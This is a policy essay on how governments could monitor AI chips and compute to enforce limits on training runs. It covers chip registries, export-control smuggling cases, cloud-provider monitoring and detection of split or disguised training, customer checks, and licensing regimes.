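Two groups have worked out in detail how governments could keep track of AI chips. One is the AI Futures Project, a small research group. Its scenario *AI 2040*, which contains Plan A, recommends that the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Companies would continue to develop AI under a limit that rises over time. The other group works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes something closer to a ban. Its draft treaty would forbid large training runs for as long as the danger lasts, possibly for decades.

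Both plans depend on knowing where each chip is, from the factory until somebody destroys it.

### Following a chip

Plan A would regulate chips much as the United States regulates controlled drugs, with registration and inspection from the factory to the data centre. The MIRI draft would monitor the plants that make high-bandwidth memory and processors, then packaging, testing and server assembly. Inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices, the operation that makes up most AI computation. A plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

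The MIRI draft would normally allow chip sales between member countries and block sales to anyone else. The United States and China would both have to approve each sale of chipmaking machines. This rule is stricter because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing chips for many.

Plan A requires permission for resale, while the MIRI draft covers every move of chips, even within one country. The owner's government would give 14 days' notice to a joint inspection body, which would have to approve the move and could send someone to watch it.

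Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would give the inspection body a register of its AI chip clusters, listing their locations, the number and type of chips in each, and serial numbers where available. It would update the register every 90 days, and inspectors could check it against the chips in the racks. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction, because otherwise an owner could report a chip as scrap and sell it.

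Chips could also help prove their location. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that completes this round trip within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, a chip in Malaysia could pass this test but one in Shenzhen could not. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the answer from elsewhere, and an owner could leave the chip offline, although silence would be a reason to send an inspector. Scher and colleagues don't want to rely on such methods yet, citing an estimate that mechanisms able to resist a competent state would take two to five years to develop.

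They would therefore gather the chips into declared data centres that inspectors can enter. Large data centres could stay in place and remain privately owned. A company with a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Plan A's data centres must also be very secure against cyberattack to pass inspection. The summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) calls the audited sites "whitesites".

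The last thing to check is what the chips are doing. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes Plan A, in which data centres that train AI publish basic information, such as the size of their training runs, and somebody must be able to prove that the data centres are running the code they claim to run. The chips would eventually contain software that lets either government halt them at any time. Until that software is ready, the plan would rely on cruder kill switches.

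The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present, and smaller runs need no approval. Further training of existing models has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. To check compliance, inspectors could use cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared work to see whether they get the same result. They could also make use of the fact that, with present methods, chips exchange much more data during training than during inference. An owner whose chips are joined by slow cables can therefore run a finished model but can't practically train a new one.

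Continuous inspection of private companies is already normal in some industries. Scher and colleagues point out that the American nuclear regulator stations two inspectors at each commercial power plant, and that slaughterhouses can't operate unless federal inspectors are on site.

Neither set of checks is designed to find forbidden agents. The MIRI draft lets people keep running existing models. It says that verifying that nobody is training a new model is much easier than verifying that an existing one isn't doing something dangerous, and that controls on inference would require more invasive measures. The draft also bans some research into better algorithms, because people could otherwise build more capable models without exceeding the limits on compute.

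### How small a cluster must inspectors find?

The time that a training run takes depends on its size and on the number and speed of the chips:

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a reasonable estimate is that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its full speed at the 16-bit precision often used for training. At that rate, eight H100s would perform 3.2 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and take about 3.1 × 10⁸ seconds, or ten years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

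The table repeats this calculation for larger clusters. The last column shows how hard Scher and colleagues think it would be to find clusters of roughly each size.

| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Difficulty of finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 years | 990 years | Probably quite difficult |
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | Probably quite difficult |
| 100 | 9½ months | 79 years | Starts to become difficult below this size |
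| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9½ months | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Easy |

A secret project that trained for a year would need about 80 H100s to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. These cost around $3 million and fit into a few server racks. Based on Sastry and colleagues' figures for a large cluster, they would draw about 100 kilowatts, roughly the average consumption of 80 American homes. Nobody would notice a site that small from a satellite. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, the project would need about 8,000 chips and 10 megawatts, which is close to the size that Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find.

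The compute limit therefore largely determines how intrusive inspections must be. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would let inspectors concentrate on industrial buildings, but it would permit training runs more than thirty times as large as the one that produced DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would forbid new training runs as large as DeepSeek-V3's, but it would require inspectors to look for equipment that fits in an office.

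The MIRI draft deals with this by requiring owners to declare every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, and says the threshold might have to fall to 8. By the calculation above, an undeclared cluster of 16 would need five years to reach the ban line. Scher and colleagues estimate only two years, because they assume that the project uses faster 8-bit arithmetic and keeps its chips busy half the time. On their assumptions, about 32 H100s could reach the line in one year, so the threshold leaves less room for error than the five-year figure suggests.

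The limit applies to computing power, so the number of chips it allows falls as chips improve. A single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200s already exceeds it. Very few people own such a server, and the limit in the draft was chosen partly so that hobbyists would not break the rules by accident.

Somebody could still buy chips a few at a time and connect them later. The draft would require governments to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, but not to register every chip. It would also treat several small groups of chips as one cluster if they worked together over a network, but inspectors would have to discover the connection first. The draft predicts that few loose chips would be left once governments had registered the larger clusters. Governments would search for undeclared ones through distributors' sales records, interviews with technicians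 who build data centres, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. These methods all focus on people in the industry.

Plan A gives a more optimistic impression of how much a search could find, and its summary mentions tracking 98.5% of chips. But a percentage of the world's chips is a poor measure of safety, because the danger depends on how many untracked chips one organisation could bring together. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had around 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 1.5% of that is 330,000. If their owners had divided these chips into 330 clusters of 1,000, each cluster could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, but they would find it very hard to train anything large if they had scattered the chips in ones and twos. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total.

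### Four years of export controls

No country has tried either scheme. The nearest precedent is the American attempt to keep advanced AI chips out of China, which has relied on export licences and on sellers knowing their customers.

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for chips above certain performance levels. Nvidia responded by selling China two modified chips, the A800 and H800, which fell just below the limits. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, told Congress that, according to former officials, the problem was clear within the government by December 2022. But the government didn't change the limits until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China over those twelve months, though that total includes other products. A limit on training runs could have the same weakness, since laboratories would have a reason to design runs that fall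 just below it.

After the limits changed, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal to about 220,000 H100s, before the Commerce Department required licences for them in April 2025. The US government lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip.

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced it would also approve sales to China of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H100. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues for keeping export controls and calls the H200 the most powerful AI chip the United States has ever approved for China. A rule in January 2026 set the conditions for such sales. According to Alexander's essay, chipmakers must identify their customers, as banks do, and show that those customers identify their own customers.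 They must also certify how well the customers' customers protect the chips from theft, and that customers won't disclose the weights of models trained on the chips without informing the American government. An independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than reported.

Alexander uses the rule to show that a government can impose much of Plan A's paperwork without anyone calling it dystopian. That is a fair answer to critics who think such duties are unprecedented, but it doesn't show that the duties work, especially when the chips are going to a country whose government does not share the aim. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that the H200 sales help Chinese companies overcome their short-term shortage of compute for frontier training and don't seem to have weakened China's effort to replace American chips.

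### Counting the smuggled chips

Nobody knows how many chips have reached China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, made an early guess that the number for 2023 would be in the hundreds, or perhaps the low thousands (CNAS, 2023).

For 2024 the same organisation estimated 140,000 chips, with a 90% range from 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips (CNAS, 2025). Where sellers gave figures, listings averaged about 1,200 processors for servers and 400 for separate cards. Together the listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though the researchers warned that sellers' claims were patchy and probably unreliable.

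Epoch AI has made the most thorough estimate. It puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of all China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. Epoch AI reached it by two routes:

- The first counts chips as they leave legal supply chains. Indictments and news investigations allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total to allow for false allegations and then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000.
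- The second counts chips on sale in China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely number of chips that each sold, and added some for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median was 700,000.

The two results are close, but both depend heavily on guesses. For the first estimate, Epoch AI assumed that investigators had detected about a quarter of the smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the allegedly smuggled chips, and no court has yet decided either. The second estimate uses much of CNAS's method. A third, by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, but also builds on the CNAS figures. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent estimates would be.

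The estimates leave out Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries. American rules generally permit this, so a company that can't buy a chip may not need to smuggle one.

Still, some facts don't depend on the models. Dealers in China have offered controlled chips openly, because selling them isn't illegal there. Prosecutors also have documents showing how particular shipments moved.

### What the prosecutions show

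On 1 October 2026 American authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes the alleged method. Lui and his partners told manufacturers that the servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where American companies could send such equipment without a licence. Freight companies then took the servers on to China. One purchase order was for 27 servers containing H100 chips, at a total of about $7.6 million. A packing list showed them going from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, but a partner allegedly told a Malaysian official soon afterwards that all 27 had gone to China.

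If each server held the usual eight chips, this order contained 216 H100s. They could reach the MIRI draft's ban threshold in under five months. According to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*, the alleged shipments were in 2023 and 2024, so whoever received the servers had about two years to use them before the arrest.

The biggest case concerns Supermicro, an American server manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged one of its co-founders with illegally diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and he pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors say an intermediary bought $2.5 billion worth of servers but had nowhere to put so many. They specifically allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025.

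The other large allegation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors and that Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. Megaspeed says it obeys export law. Missing chips aren't proof of smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. But the discrepancy appeared because someone compared purchases with installed machines, as inspectors would do routinely under either plan.

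Other countries have begun to prosecute too. Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 for illegally exporting Nvidia's B300 chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. The United States has also moved to close off some indirect routes. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will require licences for advanced chips sent to five more countries, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

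Investigators built these cases from the suspects' invoices, shipping papers, emails and bank records, without having to monitor the public. But they usually arrived late, and late enforcement weakens a training ban more than an export ban. A court can punish someone for training a forbidden model, but it can't easily recover the weights once that person has copied them.

### Making chips report their location

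Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 that would require chipmakers to track advanced processors and tell the government if they suspect that any have reached forbidden users, according to Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*. The bill would allow several methods, including inspections, sworn statements from companies and location signals from the chips.

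The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this. Foster's account is plausible because Nvidia already offers customers a program for monitoring their chips that can show which country the chips are in. However, a tool for willing customers doesn't have to withstand tampering by smugglers.

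The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is fairly weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), an essay by a blogger who says she has no legal background, points out that it lets the Commerce Department choose a single method from the list. The department could choose "periodic" inspections, which might give owners time to move chips before the inspectors arrive, and it would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The text she quotes applies only to chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it would not require tracking for chips that stay in the United States.

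The bill also would not let anyone switch off a stolen chip. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that Foster plans a stricter bill next year, under which operators of advanced processors would need a licence and each chip would have to verify that licence before connecting. A domestic ban would need rules closer to these.

The Chip Security Act gained support in November 2026 after a scandal over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill already included it, along with two other bills on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). One would give Congress more oversight of chip sales, and the other would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing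 legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that all three were still pending on 3 December. The head of an AI safety campaign group put the chance of at least a couple of these measures passing at up to 65%.

### From an export ban to a domestic ban

Despite the smuggling, the controls seem to have limited China's access to compute. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese AI companies, particularly start-ups, have less compute than their American competitors. He attributed this to export controls, the lower performance and availability of Chinese chips, and a shortage of capital. With several causes involved, it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to the controls.

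Restrictions on chipmaking equipment may have had a larger effect than restrictions on chips. David Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Lithography machines are few, enormous and dependent on the manufacturer's support, so they are much harder to smuggle than servers. This is a reason for a domestic ban to begin monitoring at the factory, although doing so would not cover chips that people already have.

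A domestic ban would have some advantages over export controls. American officials can't search a data centre in China or arrest a dealer in Shenzhen, but at home they could prosecute buyers as well as sellers and get a warrant when chips went missing. They could also make owners declare their chips before any disappeared, whereas export officials have had to trace many chips through invoices years later. If China joined the agreement, its dealers would lose their legal market too. A smaller share of chips would probably escape such a regime, though no data from the export controls show how much smaller.

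But a training ban also has to meet a much higher standard than an export control, which can succeed despite some leakage if it keeps China well behind the United States. A single hidden cluster could be enough to defeat a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's middle estimate of the smuggled compute is equivalent to about 8,000 clusters of 80 H100s, each able to reach that limit within a year. Even if a domestic regime reduced leakage by 99%, the remaining 6,600 H100-equivalents might be enough for 80 forbidden projects. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, they would not be enough to finish even one project within a year. The record of export controls is therefore fairly encouraging for a ban on the largest training runs but discouraging for a ban at the level MIRI proposes.

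The record of US export controls on chips also raises doubts about whether governments would keep the rules in place. The United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, allowed it again in July and approved a much stronger chip in December, while Nvidia and AMD lobbied against restrictions. Those rules affected sales to a rival country. A domestic ban would restrict how American companies, which buy most of these chips, could use them, and those companies would have at least as much reason to lobby as Nvidia and AMD did.

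## What could cloud providers see and refuse?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so controls on chip sales affect them only indirectly. Cloud companies can restrict them more directly. As Heim and Egan note in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, a provider needs only its billing records to monitor and limit how much computing each customer uses.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that providers help governments to regulate frontier AI in four roles:

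- As a securer, a provider would protect the weights of customers' models from thieves.
- As a record keeper, it would log how many chips each large customer rented and for how long, and give the log to the authorities when the law required.
- As a verifier, it would check that a customer who declared several small training runs was not really carrying out one large run.
- As an enforcer, it would refuse to supply chips for a large run until the developer proved that the government had approved it.

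Refusing is the easiest of these, because providers can already close any customer's account. Security is harder. Heim and colleagues think good current practice stops opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not hackers who work for a state. Verification is the main difficulty for a ban, because a provider has to know which customers to refuse.

### What a provider knows without reading customer data

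Heim and colleagues studied providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers about what they record.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power draw, network traffic | Yes, for maintenance and some billing | Partly, by changing how the program runs, which would probably slow it down |
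| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, in the same way |
| Code, training data, model settings | No | Not applicable |

A provider can use the number of chips and the hours of use to calculate the most computation a customer could have done. A customer who rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days can't perform more than 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even at the chips' full speed. If the law banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the provider could clear this customer without knowing anything about its work. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, even a customer with 400 chips could in theory break the law within the month, so the provider would need to find out what many more of its customers were doing.

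### Telling training from other work

A large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks. The machines exchange data with one another in a regular pattern but send little to the internet. A model that serves the public constantly receives requests and returns answers, and its workload usually rises and falls with demand. Scientific simulations can also occupy a large cluster, but their patterns of calculation and communication are different.

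In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether software could tell these kinds of work apart. They ran 162 different jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip and recorded nine measurements every second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. None of these measurements exposes a customer's code or data. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It caught about 99% of the training runs and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other jobs.

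A 3% error rate could still cause trouble. If 20 of a provider's 1,000 large jobs were training runs, the classifier would flag nearly all 20, along with about 30 jobs that weren't. Inspectors could follow up 50 alarms, but a provider couldn't reasonably cut off 50 customers automatically. The classifier also detects training of any kind, most of which would remain legal, so the provider would have to combine its results with an estimate of each job's size.

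Customers might also disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguises, such as alternating training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. They tested the classifier on each family after training it on the others, and its accuracy averaged 92%. Against the most difficult disguises, it fell to between 43% and 87%. A customer who disguises training must still do all the arithmetic, and usually does it more slowly. The experiments used at most eight chips at a time, so they are only indirect evidence about clusters of 10,000.

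The difference between training and inference may also shrink. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the successful attempts. Much of the compute goes into making the attempts, which is inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable basis for regulation as fine-tuning improves and developers use more compute to run models.

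### Why agents look like any other model

None of these readings would show whether a model is acting as an agent. Whether a chatbot is answering a question or an agent is choosing its next command, the chips take in text and compute more text. The scaffolding that turns the output into actions doesn't need an AI chip and can run on a laptop or another company's server. The provider might notice that requests arrive day and night, or that the customer's machines contact many websites, but a translation service or a search engine could look much the same.

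The content of the requests would reveal much more, but providers normally don't look at it. Heim and colleagues consider it unacceptable to give them general access to customers' code and data. *Compute Monitoring* discusses constitutional limits that might apply in the United States if a provider searched data for the government. Confidential computing could help a little. The chip hides the customer's data from the provider but issues a signed statement about what it has run. A customer might use this to prove it was running an approved model, but that wouldn't show how the model was used, since the same model could answer homework questions for one user and work as an unsupervised agent for another.

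Cloud companies could therefore enforce a limit on how much inference a customer runs, but not a ban on agents as such. They could enforce a reporting threshold like Aguirre's, for example, because a provider could find everyone who rents a thousand H100s by searching its invoices.

### One job, four accounts

Suppose a law forbids training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, and a developer wants to do a run of exactly that size. It opens four accounts across three cloud companies. Through each account it rents 10,000 H100s for 72 days, which at a realistic speed is enough for 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the limit.

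The developer could use the accounts one after another, copying the partly trained weights to the next provider each time, and finish in nine and a half months. It could also use all four clusters at once and have them regularly exchange updates. Training would then take 72 days if the exchanges were instantaneous. Researchers call either method compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules.

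*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to catch both. Each provider would flag any job that exceeded a threshold for total computation, speed, or bandwidth between machines. For a legal limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the paper suggests flagging jobs from 10²⁴ upwards, so the providers would flag all four of these. A regulator would then add up the computation in each customer's flagged jobs, including those that ran in sequence and those that exchanged a lot of data while running side by side. Here the total is 10²⁶ FLOP, so the regulator would send inspectors.

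Several records would give the developer away:

- The rental records show four large jobs that follow one another closely or run over the same dates.
- The network records show where data went. If the model has a trillion parameters and each takes two bytes, every full copy of its weights is about two terabytes. Traffic at regular intervals would point to clusters training together, since an ordinary training job has little reason to communicate with the outside world.
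- The payment and login records may show one bank account behind several customers, or the same staff using all four accounts.

No provider could work this out alone, because each would see only jobs that were individually legal. All three would have to report each job's size and dates, where the data went and who the customer was, either to one another or to a regulator. Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) also recommends that providers share information to identify people who buy computing from several companies at once.

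Identifying customers is probably the weakest part of the plan. Seferis and Fist's method adds up each customer's jobs, and to protect privacy it would let providers report code numbers instead of names. The totals are reliable only if every provider uses the same code for the same owner. If a developer registered four companies with four different directors, the regulator would see four separate totals, each well under the limit, until someone traced the payments or network traffic back to the developer.

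Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method could also fail if a developer trained parts of a model almost independently and combined them at the end, which would leave little traffic to detect. They note that nobody has shown such training to work at frontier scale. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) is less confident about detection. The machines that trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could deliberately lengthen the interval to blur the traffic pattern.

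A developer could avoid cloud companies altogether by buying chips and spreading them among small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly training a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B under the MIRI draft's rules would cost about $441 million, and that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost several billion dollars. Auditors who examine an organisation's purchases could instead look for spending of that size.

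### What banks have learned about checking customers

These proposals are based on know-your-customer checks, which legally require a seller to establish who a customer is and sometimes what the purchase is for. American banks must identify their customers and report cash transactions above $10,000 and anything suspicious. Splitting a deposit to avoid a report is itself a crime.

These checks are expensive and their results are poor. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software and so has an interest in the subject, estimated that financial companies in the United States and Canada spend $61 billion a year fighting financial crime. American institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 financial year, far more than investigators could examine closely. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less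 than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system.

Some banks have also neglected their duties. TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. It had left most of its transactions unmonitored for six years while executives held down compliance spending, and three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

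Cloud companies would have an easier job in one respect, because they would need to investigate far fewer people. At $2 to $3 an hour for each H100, a typical price in 2025, each account in the example above would cost the developer $35 million to $50 million. The provider could spend $100,000 investigating such a customer, which is less than 0.3% of the bill. It could afford the inquiries that banks make about their riskiest clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company's real owners.

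This advantage also depends on the limit. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 1,000 H100s for a month, which costs roughly $1.5 million to $2 million. Many ordinary companies spend that much on computing, so a limit that low would require providers to check more customers, including those with smaller contracts. Providers would also struggle to identify who owns shell companies, as banks long have. This got harder in March 2025, when the US Treasury exempted American companies from a rule requiring them to report their real owners.

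### What the law requires now

The United States nearly required cloud providers to check their customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who used their services to train large AI models, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). The proposal carried out two presidential orders, a January 2021 order on cyberattacks and Biden's October 2023 order on AI.

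The proposal was a poor fit for a ban on autonomous AI. It covered every foreign customer, however small, but not American developers, who had to report their own training runs under Biden's order. i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal didn't define the affected services coherently or explain clearly enough what a satisfactory check would involve.

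Biden's order is no longer in force, and the Commerce Department has not made the proposal binding. CNAS (2026) noted in June that cloud providers still had no binding obligation to verify their customers or share that information with the government. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced that month, would do little to change this. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes it as allowing providers to voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

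Congress has paid more attention to Chinese companies that rent chips they can't legally buy. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that for nearly twenty years cloud companies have worked on the understanding that renting out computing power doesn't count as an export. The Remote Access Security Act would let the government apply export controls to remote use when it could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. eeNews Europe reported that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November.

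Without waiting for the Senate, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November that tightened controls on remote access to advanced AI chips, including through data centres in third countries, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. The rule may be open to challenge in court. When the bill's Senate sponsors introduced their version, Senator McCormick's office (2025) said that existing law gave the department no authority to require a licence for remote use.

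Even a secure rule on remote access would be only a partial precedent, because it is meant to stop foreign customers from using American chips. A domestic ban would also need providers to check American companies, and Congress has not written a law that requires this.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but it doesn't require cloud companies to check that they have done so. The EU separately requires owners of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for about 400 H100s, to report each site's energy use and data traffic. Those reports give totals for the whole site and don't identify customers. Neither the United Kingdom nor Japan appears to require cloud companies to check who is training large models.

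### Would providers refuse their best customers?

Heim and colleagues warn that a cloud provider and an AI developer have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports if they are close partners or parts of the same company, since both profit from rapid progress in AI.

Shenzhen University's use of A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud seems to support the worry. The university has links to the Chinese government, and *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that its use of the chips came to light only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. But renting those chips was generally legal, so Amazon had no duty to refuse. The case is good evidence that providers won't volunteer to police their customers, but weaker evidence of how they would behave if they faced prosecution.

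Nvidia's recent conduct suggests that legal risk can change a company's behavior. In November 2026, sources told CNBC that Nvidia had warned its customers about the Remote Access Security Act and would no longer sell to any that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. The restriction is loose, since a cloud company with 100,000 chips could still rent 50,000 to Chinese customers. Still, Nvidia was prepared to turn away some business before the bill became law, though it was also under pressure from Congress over its links with Megaspeed.

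Providers would also lose less from a training ban than the size of their contracts suggests, because they could still rent chips to the same developers for inference and to other customers for work that remained legal. A limit on inference would cost them more.

TD Bank's record shows that a legal duty isn't enough if a company expects to get away with ignoring it. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend spot checks, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly licences for the providers themselves. They also suggest that competition law could limit the closest partnerships between providers and developers.

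Inspectors would need measurements that the provider couldn't alter. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier relies on readings from the chips, which a dishonest owner could falsify unless the hardware prevented it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a probe outside the chip. From five seconds of an H200's power draw, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Their experiment measured one chip at a time, and fitting a probe to every chip in a large data centre would take a lot of work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes a detector that would need only the power draw of the whole building, but the tests used simulated data. For now, inspectors who suspected a provider of lying would have to rely mostly on site visits,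 invoices and people willing to talk.

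## What could licensing and liability make the laboratories do?

A cloud provider can measure how much computing a laboratory uses, but the laboratory's staff know much more. They choose what to train, test what the model can do, and decide whether to sell it as a chatbot or as an agent that works unsupervised. A government can influence these decisions by requiring a licence in advance or by making the laboratory pay for harm afterwards.

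### What a licence would control

Under a licensing law, nobody may carry out a licensed activity without permission. American drug regulation is a typical example. A company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration before it tests a new drug on people, and again before it sells the drug. Approval comes with conditions, such as what the label must say. The agency can withdraw its approval if the drug turns out to be dangerous.

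An AI licence could similarly apply before training or before release. Officials who license training must decide before anyone knows what the model will be able to do, so they can judge only the planned compute and the developer's security and past conduct. Officials who license releases can test the finished model, but by then staff can use it internally and thieves can try to steal it. *How to not build AGI* warns against building systems before deciding whether they are safe, because developers will be under enormous pressure to use anything that cost so much to make.

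Aguirre proposes licences in tiers. Developers of the weakest covered models would only have to notify the regulator, while those planning the most capable ones would have to give quantitative guarantees of safety, security and controllability before development began. They would support each application with a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe enough), which independent auditors would check. Because the burden of proof would be on the developer, the licensing law would in effect ban powerful autonomous systems for as long as nobody could write a convincing safety case for one.

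Licensing conditions could also restrict autonomy directly. For example, a regulator might let a laboratory sell a model that writes code only if a person approves each command before the laboratory's own software runs it. Auditors could check this by reading the software and a sample of its logs, but they would find it harder to check what customers do with the model in their own programs.

Aviation shows the strength of such a system and a common weakness. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes had killed 346 people. The aircraft didn't return to service in the United States for about 20 months, while Boeing changed the flight-control software and the agency set new training requirements for pilots. But the agency had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. An AI regulator would be tempted to do the same, because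 the laboratories employ many of the people who understand frontier models best.

### Which existing rules could stop a model?

The European Union has the clearest power already in force. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If it has serious concerns about risks across the EU, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine it for refusing.

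This power covers the European market. Developers don't need permission to train, and the Act exempts most research and development before a model goes on sale. A laboratory in California could therefore withdraw a model from Europe and keep using it at home. Aguirre also thinks enforcement against American companies is weak.

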